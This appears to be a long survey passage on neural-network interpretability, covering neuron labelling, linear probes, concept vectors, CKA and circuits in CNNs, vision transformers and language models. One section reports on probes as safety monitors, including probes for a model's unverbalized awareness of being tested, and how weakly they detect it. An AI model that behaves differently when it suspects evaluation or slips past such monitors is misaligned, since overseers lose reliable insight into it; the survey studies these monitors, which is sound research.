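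Even in CNNs, the alignment between units and concepts varies. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors in a version of AlexNet trained with batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations during training. They suspected that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns, but did not test this.

### Descriptions without pixel labels

Network dissection can run on a ViT once the patch tokens are rearranged into their original grid. Its more general drawback is that adding a concept to the Broden dataset requires images with that concept marked pixel by pixel. Two methods from 2022 avoided this requirement.

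MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes a phrase for each unit. It collects the 15 pictures that activate the unit most and masks the regions where the unit is active. Let E be this set of regions. MILAN looks for the description d that maximizes

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

The first term is the probability that a person would describe the regions with d, which MILAN estimates with a captioning model. The second is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all, and subtracting it penalizes vague descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 3% for these regions and 2% in general, and the corresponding probabilities for "grass near animals" are 2% and 0.01%. With λ at 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues used, the scores are −2.72 and −2.07, so MILAN chooses the more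 specific phrase.

To train the models behind these probabilities, they paid people to write 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 units in seven networks. One was DINO, a ViT trained without labels, from which they took 100 MLP neurons in each of the 12 layers. When they trained MILAN only on descriptions of CNN units and applied it to DINO, its phrases had a similarity of 0.34 to the human ones. The score was 0.28 from AlexNet to a ResNet and 0.35 the other way round, so MILAN transferred to a transformer about as well as it did between these CNNs.

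All these scores are low, partly because people disagree about what a unit shows. The human descriptions of DINO's neurons had a similarity of only 0.23 to one another. MILAN also made plain mistakes, such as labelling a DINO neuron "athletes" when it responded to the crowd behind them. But the labels were still useful on a CNN. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures that often had the class name printed in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names. Removing 13 neurons that MILAN had labelled as responding to text raised its accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%.

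MILAN still needs human descriptions, which limits its use on unfamiliar kinds of images, as Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy*. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes this requirement by using CLIP, which can already score how well any word fits any picture. CLIP scores every word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common in English, against every picture in an unlabelled set. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the method averages each unit's activation map into one number per picture. The unit's label is the word whose CLIP scores best match its activations.

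Simple cosine similarity was a poor way to measure the match. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the word list, it gave only 16% of the output units of a ResNet-50 their correct name. Oikarinen and Weng got 95% with a score similar to MILAN's:

score(t) = Σᵢ log(1 + qᵢ · (p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − log p(t)

Here p(t | xᵢ) is the probability CLIP assigns to word t for picture xᵢ, and p(t) measures how well the word fits the top pictures of units in general. The weight qᵢ falls from 0.998 for the picture that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. If CLIP assigns the word a probability of zero on the top picture, the score drops by 6.2, compared with 3.5 for a zero on the hundredth.

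CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for network dissection. Human raters gave its labels an average score of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random words. Oikarinen and Weng estimated that 20 to 30% of units had no simple label. The method also averages each unit's activation map, which discards information about where the unit is active. It labelled one early unit "zebra" when the unit probably detected stripes, and it missed another that responded to white backgrounds.

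The same averaging means the method needs only one number per unit and picture, so it doesn't depend on the architecture. Oikarinen and Weng ran it on ViT-B/16 and found that the most interpretable units often responded to places such as kitchens and highways, although the model had learned to classify objects. They showed only selected examples. The units were coordinates of the encoder's output, which has no privileged basis.

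### From colours to objects

In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in four ViTs layer by layer. All four had 12 blocks and differed only in their training. One learned from labelled pictures, DINOv2 from unlabelled ones, MAE by filling in hidden patches, and CLIP from pictures with captions. In each block, the researchers labelled the 768 outputs of the MLP layer, using 113,305 pictures and the same 20,000 words. They kept only the labels that scored above their layer's average, about 310 to 330 per layer, and sorted the 1,450 different words that remained into categories.

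Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, for example, 19 units had the label "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had about twice as many.

Training affected the mix of concepts that units stood for. About a quarter of the labelled units in CLIP's late layers stood for activities, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. In MAE's middle layers, nearly half stood for textures and materials.

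A ResNet-50 showed the same overall progression as the ViTs, but its middle layers had more textures and fewer objects and natural things. Small receptive fields push a CNN's early units towards simple patterns, but ViTs don't have this limit, so their similar progression must have another cause. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of nonlinear processing in any architecture.

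Dorszewski and colleagues' choice of units is a weak point. They labelled an MLP layer's 768 outputs, which have no privileged basis, unlike the 3,072 neurons that Ghiasi and colleagues visualized. Their cutoff keeps every label that scores above the layer's average, so it leaves a large group of "reliable" labels even in a layer where no unit is interpretable. They did not rotate the outputs to see how many labels would remain.

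The progression probably doesn't depend on this. If a layer represents mostly colours and textures, arbitrary directions in it should mostly get labels for colours and textures too. The results are therefore better evidence about what each layer represents than about what any single unit means.

### Explanations of language-model neurons

Neurons in language models can also be labeled automatically, using text instead of images. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 first read passages with the neuron's activation marked on each token and wrote a short explanation. It was then given only that explanation and new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

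An explanation can score fairly high even if it leaves out much of what activates a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. If the explanation covers only the first of the two active tokens, so that GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is still 0.75.

Even so, the vast majority of the explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title. Just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and the method did worse on larger models. These were MLP neurons, so the lack of a privileged basis can't explain the low scores. Polysemantic neurons are one likely cause, since a short explanation can't cover several unrelated meanings.

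The few high scores were not reliable either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neuron was active on all the text its explanation described and on nothing else. They also intervened on neurons to see whether the model used them to represent the concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

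### How researchers test labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example of how a score can mislead. A neuron responds to pets, and the test pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the three pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" fits all of them and gets a perfect score. If the test checks only whether pictures matching the label activate the neuron, "dog" gets a perfect score. Intersection over union, the measure from 2017, gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

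They turned this into two tests for scoring methods. One randomly deletes half the places where a concept is present, and the other adds as many false ones as there are true ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed, including correlation and intersection over union. Correlation failed when half the examples came from the neuron's strongest activations, as in the work of Bills and colleagues, because it often failed to detect labels that were too broad. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in highly rated explanations.

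These problems affect the best current comparison of automatic labels on CNNs and ViTs, which is in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026). It uses the CoSy benchmark, which generates pictures of a label and checks whether they activate the unit more than other pictures do. The table gives the probability that they do, where 0.5 is chance, for LINE, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which combines labelled concepts with logical operators.

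| Network | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| DINOv3 (ViT) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The two older methods did clearly worse on the ViTs. But the ResNet units came after a ReLU, while the ViT units were coordinates of the final token vectors, so the kind of unit differed as well as the architecture. Labelling the ViTs' MLP neurons would help separate the two effects.

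LINE has a built-in advantage on the benchmark because it searches for labels that do well on almost the same test. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the method measures how strongly they activate the unit. The language model then uses the results to propose another label, and the process runs for ten rounds. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that tests based on generated pictures favour labels that are too specific.

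For language models, a common test in 2026 is simpler than predicting every activation. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then uses the description to decide which of 20 new passages activate it. Ten do and ten don't, so guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in a transformer that allows only a few to be active at once scored 0.866, and the reported improvement of 43% implies about 0.61 for an ordinary transformer. Labels that are too broad can also pass this test. If a neuron responds only to loud noises, the label "sounds" would pass as long as none of the ten inactive passages mentions a quiet noise.

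*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by adding passages that activate a similar feature but not the one in question. It also uses two language models to test each other's descriptions, so that neither is used to test its own. Its features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Much automatic labelling, including in vision, now targets SAE features instead of neurons. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses vision-language models to label both ResNet channels and SAE features of CLIP. Some researchers still label SAE features in ViTs by hand.

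Human checks of these labels remain small. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of units in a medical search system and predicted whether each unit would respond to a given passage. Their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The units came from the 60 that scored highest for interpretability, so the result is weak evidence about typical units.

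### What a vocabulary leaves out

A method that picks labels from a list can't find a concept that isn't on it. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a clear meaning would score badly if Broden lacked the concept, so a low count of detectors can result from gaps in Broden as much as from the network itself. Hernandez and colleagues added that fixed lists are worst at finding unexpected behaviour, which audits are often meant to find.

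A longer list of words produces better labels. When Oikarinen and Weng used 20,000 words instead of 3,000, the average similarity between their labels and the true class names rose from 0.42 to 0.53. For specialized images, researchers can replace both the list and the model that scores it, as *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) does for mammograms. But even a long list of single words can't express a combination such as grass near animals.

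Methods that write their own descriptions can find concepts that a fixed list leaves out. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that an average of 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from standard lists. In one case, LINE started from "pool table" and arrived at "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. But these methods can describe only what their models have learned to recognize. MILAN labelled one unit "noodle dishes" because it did not recognize brass instruments. Free-form descriptions are also harder to count, whereas a fixed list let Bau and colleagues compare the number of concepts in different networks.

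None of these replies helps if a unit represents something people have no word for, which OpenAI raises as a possibility for language models. An automatic labeller would then either give the unit a low score or assign it the nearest familiar word, and a test with few examples that almost fit the word might not reveal that it is wrong.

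## Linear probes, concept vectors and similarity measures

Network dissection labels units one at a time, so its results depend on whether single units represent recognisable concepts. Linear probes, concept activation vectors and centred kernel alignment don't have this limitation because they use a whole layer's activations at once, and all three ran unchanged on transformers.

### Linear probes

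A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations while leaving the network itself alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it the form

p = softmax(Wa + b)

where a is the vector of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights, and p is its predicted probability for each class. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, they trained a probe after each of the 16 blocks to predict the ImageNet class. The error was 94% after the first block and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last.

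A linear probe can do better at deeper layers even though no layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it. The probe measures how easily a weighted sum can separate the classes, and a network can make that easier while losing information. In a small CNN for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that even the random weights of the untrained network were enough to cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

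Probes don't need a privileged basis, because their weights can adjust to any rotation of the activations, so they work as well on a transformer's residual stream as on a CNN's channels. Transformers are also easier to probe, because CNN layers can have far more activations. Alain and Bengio had to average each ResNet channel over its positions, and at one layer of Inception v3 they kept a random 1,000 of 426,320 activations. In ViT-B/16, each token has 768 activations in every block.

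### Concept activation vectors

A probe shows that a layer contains information about stripes, but not whether stripes make the network more likely to answer "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a second step to measure this. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector. If s(a) is the class score that the rest of the network computes from activations a, the sensitivity to the concept is

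S = lim_{ε→0} [s(a + εv) − s(a)] / ε = ∇s(a) · v

Suppose a layer has two units and the stripes vector is (0.6, 0.8). For one photograph of a zebra, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1). The sensitivity S is the dot product of the two, 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. For another photograph, the gradient is (1, −2) and S is −1.0. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller, because TCAV counts only their signs.

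Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, this test rejected "dotted" despite its high score for zebra photographs.

TCAV's developers also tested the method by training four networks on pictures with captions written into them, where some of the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

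The formula is not specific to convolution, and rotating the activations changes neither S nor Grad-CAM's map. The choice of layer still matters, because every sensitivity is zero for the patch tokens after the last block of a ViT with a class token. Grad-CAM's map is blank there for the same reason.

### Where the language-model versions came from

Language researchers did not get probes from vision. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first examples to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings, and describes Alain and Bengio's proposal in vision as concurrent. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi et al., 2016), which probed sentence representations, appeared two months before Alain and Bengio's paper. Later accounts simplify this history. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits Alain and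 Bengio with the technique, while *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) stresses a debt to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain scans to learn what the brain represents.

Language research also influenced vision research. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, as well as earlier work that had found directions in word-vector space that correspond to human concepts.

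Steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour, draws more on vision research, though mostly on image generation. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) explicitly adapted a method that guides an image generator with a classifier. The adapted version used a classifier's gradient to push GPT-2's activations towards a topic or sentiment. Two influential steering papers from 2023 cite this work as a forerunner. One of them, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), also mentions directions in image generators that add a smile to a face.

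The link to concept activation vectors is looser. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) cites Kim's paper among earlier studies of concept directions, which it describes as focused mainly on vision, but presents its own approach as drawing on cognitive neuroscience. The other steering paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), shares two authors with Kim's paper, Wattenberg and Viégas. The mathematical link is closer than the citations suggest, because S is the effect of an infinitely small steering step.

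### Adding directions to activations

Turner and colleagues compute a steering vector from two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiply the difference by a constant, and add it to the residual stream while the model processes a new prompt. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. On OPT, another language model, steering reduced a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text less fluent.

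Li and colleagues instead started by training a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of the most accurate heads in the direction associated with true answers. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers to a set of misleading questions from 32.5% to 65.1%, though larger shifts made the answers less helpful.

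Several members of Turner's team had also steered a CNN. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Inspecting the maps in one layer showed that 11 of its 128 channels tracked the cheese. Changing just one of 32,768 activations often sent the network to the corresponding place in the maze. This precise edit was possible because the layer had both a spatial map and individually meaningful channels. A steering vector for a language model normally changes many coordinates at once, and no single coordinate reveals its meaning.

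### Probes on current models

Developers now use probes as safety monitors because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they need little extra compute. Recent results are mixed. Most are given as AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and applied them to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each. The AUC stayed about the same even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. Geometry helps explain this, because a vector rotated by 35 degrees still has 82% of its length along its original direction. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless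 requests that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another.

Subtler properties are harder to detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) tested ten probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested without saying so. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions computed from contrasting examples, as in steering, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these directions reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have been misleading.

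### What a successful probe proves

A probe can succeed by memorizing its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and learns random labels with 60% accuracy, while a more complex probe scores 97% and 90% on the same tasks. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 35 points for the linear probe and 7 for the complex one, so the complex probe's higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy.

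Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a lookup table is the ideal solution. They proposed comparing the original activations with an altered version instead. Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still recommends selectivity.

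Neither control addresses the more serious objection, that the model may not use the information a probe detects. Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was therefore useless for the task, but probes could predict it from the models' activations.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. Zou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and others in which performance on some tasks fell after a probe's direction was removed from the activations. Removing one direction can still leave information behind, because the model may represent a property in several directions. Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to their first, and it still distinguished true answers from false ones better than chance. Steering is also an intervention, but a large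 change may create activations that never occur in normal use. Steering therefore shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

Many current directions are the difference between two averages, with no trained classifier that could memorize labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026) compares these with random directions, in addition to the usual comparison with random labels.

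### Centred kernel alignment

A ViT and a ResNet have different units and layers of different widths, so there is no direct way to match their activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers group the same pictures instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let X and Y contain the two layers' activations, with one row per picture and each column's average subtracted. Then

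CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either layer or multiplying all its activations by the same number doesn't change it.

A CKA score alone doesn't show which distinction two layers share. For example, suppose four pictures show a dog on grass, a dog on a road, a car on grass and a car on a road. Layer A has one unit with activations 1, 1, −1 and −1, which separates dogs from cars. Layer B has one unit with activations 1, −1, 1 and −1, which separates grass from road. The CKA between A and B is 0. Layer C contains both units. Its CKA with A is 16/(4 × 5.66) = 0.71, and its CKA with B is also 0.71, although it shares a different distinction with each.

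Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten CNNs with the same design but different starting weights. For a given layer in one network, CKA identified the corresponding layer in another 99.3% of the time, while the best measure based on canonical correlation did so 15.1% of the time. They also tested CKA on transformer encoders, more than a year before the ViT paper, and both it and the older measures worked. A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, lists CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing architectures.

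### Vision transformers compared with ResNets

In August 2021, Raghu and colleagues used CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of layers within each of four ViTs and two ResNets. The ResNets had distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The ViTs were much more uniform, and even their early and late layers were fairly similar.

In a comparison of layers across the two architectures, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, so the ResNet needed more layers to reach a similar representation. The ResNet's upper half resembled about the next third of the ViT's layers. The ViT's highest layers did not resemble any of the ResNet's layers, probably because they mainly update the class token.

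Raghu and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the ViT's ability to attend to the whole image in its early layers. They grouped the attention heads in the first block by how far they attend and compared each group's output with the ResNet's lower layers. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance increased, which suggests that the long-range heads compute something that a CNN's early layers do not.

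Skip connections explain much of the uniformity. For each layer, the researchers divided the size of what the skip connection carries forward by the size of what the layer adds. This ratio was much higher in ViTs than in ResNets. In the first half of a ViT, the class token passed through mostly unchanged while the patch tokens changed more, and in the second half the pattern reversed. They also trained ViTs without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%. This experiment is stronger evidence for the role of skip connections than the similarity scores alone because it changes the suspected cause.

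Some of the contrast follows from the designs. A ViT's residual stream keeps the same width throughout, while a ResNet shrinks its maps and adds channels at several points. Kornblith and colleagues had found that ResNet layers with maps of the same size resemble one another most. CKA also gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If ViTs have a few coordinates with extreme values, as language models do, those coordinates could strongly affect the scores.

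Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that CKA reduces a comparison to one number, and added linear probes. Probes on single patch tokens in the higher layers of an ordinary ViT predicted the picture's class poorly. This is hard to reconcile with Ghiasi and colleagues' view that the last block spreads the same information to every token. The same probes did well in ViTs that average their patch tokens instead of using a class token. For large ViTs, pretraining on 300 million pictures instead of ImageNet alone raised the accuracy of probes on intermediate layers by about 30 percentage points.

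### Easy transfer and limited explanation

Probes and CKA moved to transformers easily because they need only a list of activations for each input, which any network can supply. Their earlier results did not carry over, so researchers have to fit a new probe for each new architecture. The probes that still worked after a 35-degree rotation did so only between a model and its successors.

These methods reveal little about how a network works, and their modest requirements only partly explain why. TCAV needs only activations and a gradient, and steering needs only the ability to edit activations, yet both test whether a direction affects the output. Probes and CKA can't test this because they ignore everything the network computes after the layer under study. None of these methods shows how the network detects stripes or which later parts use the stripes to predict "zebra". Finding this out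 requires tracing the computation through weights and attention heads, which depend on the architecture.

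## From InceptionV1 circuits to transformer circuits

The circuits project aimed to explain a network's computation by reading the weights between its neurons. Starting in March 2020, the online journal Distill published it as a thread of short articles about InceptionV1, whose roughly 10,000 neurons seemed few enough for a group to study one by one. When some of the same researchers turned to transformer language models, they kept this aim but rebuilt most of the method, which had no way to describe an attention head.

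### Three claims about neural networks

Olah and colleagues opened the thread with three claims. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, which are directions in a layer's activations and often single neurons. The second was that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can study as rigorously as the features. The third was that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues deliberately stated these claims in a strong form, and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

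The work had to start with neurons because a weight means little by itself. A weight of 0.3 from channel 12 to channel 40 is informative only if we know that channel 12 detects wheels and channel 40 detects cars. The team used feature visualizations to label neurons, then studied the weights between them. One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, recognizes dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

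Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. Olah added that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network as a whole. One open problem listed in the talk, which transformers soon made pressing, was how to avoid starting from scratch with each new model. One idea was to study only the differences between two networks.

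### Curve detectors

The project's most thorough study covered ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. All ten respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The team expected the study to take a week, but it took months. Gorton later found other curve detectors in the network that are not single neurons.

To measure a tuning curve, the researchers took a picture that activated one of the neurons, rotated it in small steps and recorded the responses of all ten. As the picture turned, the first neuron's activation fell and that of the neuron with the next orientation rose. Together the ten neurons respond to nearly every orientation. The team also drew artificial curves, varying orientation and curvature separately. The best drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, but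 barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

One researcher also sorted more than 800 pictures by whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing how strongly a chosen neuron had responded. Pictures that activated the neuron strongly almost always showed a curve, but weak activations were far more common. When the team weighted pictures by how much they activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributed much of the rest to noisy pictures and to faint curves the sorter had missed. This is plausible, but it leaves the evidence less clear for weak activations than for strong ones.

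The weights show how the neurons do this. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each of the ten neurons. Where the two respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. Where they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along that curve are negative. Suppose the weights are 1 at five positions along an arch for the matching early detector and −1 at the same positions for the opposite one. A matching arch activates the matching detector at all five positions and scores 5. A wavy line that activates the matching detector at two positions and the opposite one at three scores 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The real grids are slightly less exact, because the researchers obtained them by multiplying the weights of two successive layers and ignoring the ReLU in between.

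*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) traced the computation back to the pixels. Simple edge filters feed line detectors, line detectors feed early curve detectors, and the line and early curve detectors together feed the final curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the weights rotate with each neuron's preferred orientation, so an explanation of one neuron largely covers those tuned to other orientations. This reduced the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

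They then tested the explanation by building replacement neurons. A short program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, using the rules the researchers had inferred instead of copying the trained values. On drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to colour and texture. The inferred rules are therefore enough to detect curves in simple drawings, but InceptionV1 does something more on photographs. Building replacement neurons is still a much harder test than checking whether a visualization looks like a curve, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that detect nothing in particular.

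### From neurons to attention heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models. Attention heads are unlike anything in a CNN, and the residual stream has no privileged basis, so they could not treat its coordinates like the named neurons that the InceptionV1 work depended on. But layers read from and write to the stream linearly, so they could multiply weights straight through it, which InceptionV1's ReLUs do not strictly allow.

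"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" began with very small language models, which had at most two layers, usually 12 attention heads per layer, and no MLP layers. It ignored biases and folded most of the normalization into the neighbouring weights.

Their first step was to split each head in two. If xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, the head adds this to the stream at token i:

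hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The attention weights Aᵢⱼ come from a softmax over the matching scores

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The product W_QᵀW_K, which the paper calls the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product W_OW_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions. The four original matrices affect the output only through these two products, so a researcher can study the products without interpreting the queries, keys and values, which have no privileged basis.

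Distant layers can be connected in the same way. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. A neuron in the first block writes (1, 2) to it when active, and a neuron in the fifth block reads it with weights (3, −1). The effective weight from the first neuron to the second is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. Rotating the stream would change both pairs of numbers but not the virtual weight, so virtual weights are meaningful even if the stream's individual coordinates aren't.

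With these pieces, the researchers could rewrite a whole model as a sum of paths from input to output. Let W_E be the matrix that turns a token t into a vector and W_U the one that turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. For a model with one attention layer,

scoresᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) tⱼ

The first term bypasses the attention layer and depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head contributes a table showing how attending to any given token changes the score of every possible next token. Because both sides of the table are lists of tokens, each entry can be read without feature visualization. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, which makes it hard to understand as a whole. Elhage and colleagues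 compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a huge linear regression, where nothing is mysterious but nobody can hold it all in mind.

The tables did reveal a kind of mistake. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head's attention depends on the pair "keep" and "in", and its prediction depends on the pair "keep" and "mind", but no part of it depends on all three words together. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their trained models, but had not measured how much the errors reduced performance.

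### An induction head step by step

Models with two attention layers can form induction heads, which one-layer models can't. Suppose the text so far is "the red fox saw the red", with each word as one token. An induction head predicts that "fox" comes next because "fox" followed the first "red". It does this with the help of a head in the layer below.

The lower head always attends to the previous token and copies it into the current position. Afterwards, the stream at each position contains two words:

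| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | – |
| 2 | red | the |
| 3 | fox | red |
| 4 | saw | fox |
| 5 | the | saw |
| 6 | red | the |

The induction head, in the layer above, now works at position 6. Its QK circuit compares the current token, "red", with the right-hand column and finds a match only at position 3. If the match has an attention score of 5 and every other position has a score of 0, the softmax gives position 3 about 97% of the attention. The OV circuit then copies the token at position 3, "fox". If full attention would raise the output score for "fox" by 4, this raises it by about 3.9.

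One layer isn't enough because a head's matching score depends only on what the two positions contain. Without the lower head, position 3 contains "fox" but no information about the "red" before it. A one-layer model can still copy, but only by attending to earlier words that usually follow "red" in its training data. The induction head doesn't rely on those statistics. When Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the right positions.

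They also checked the weights. If the account is right, an induction head's QK circuit should match a token with itself, and its OV circuit should raise the score of the token it copies. Matrices that do this have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads scored near the maximum on this measure for both circuits. A matrix can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token, so the researchers treated this as strong evidence rather than proof.

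The example also shows how a saturated softmax can make a gradient map misleading. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a map could assign almost no importance to the first "red", even though that word determined where the head attended.

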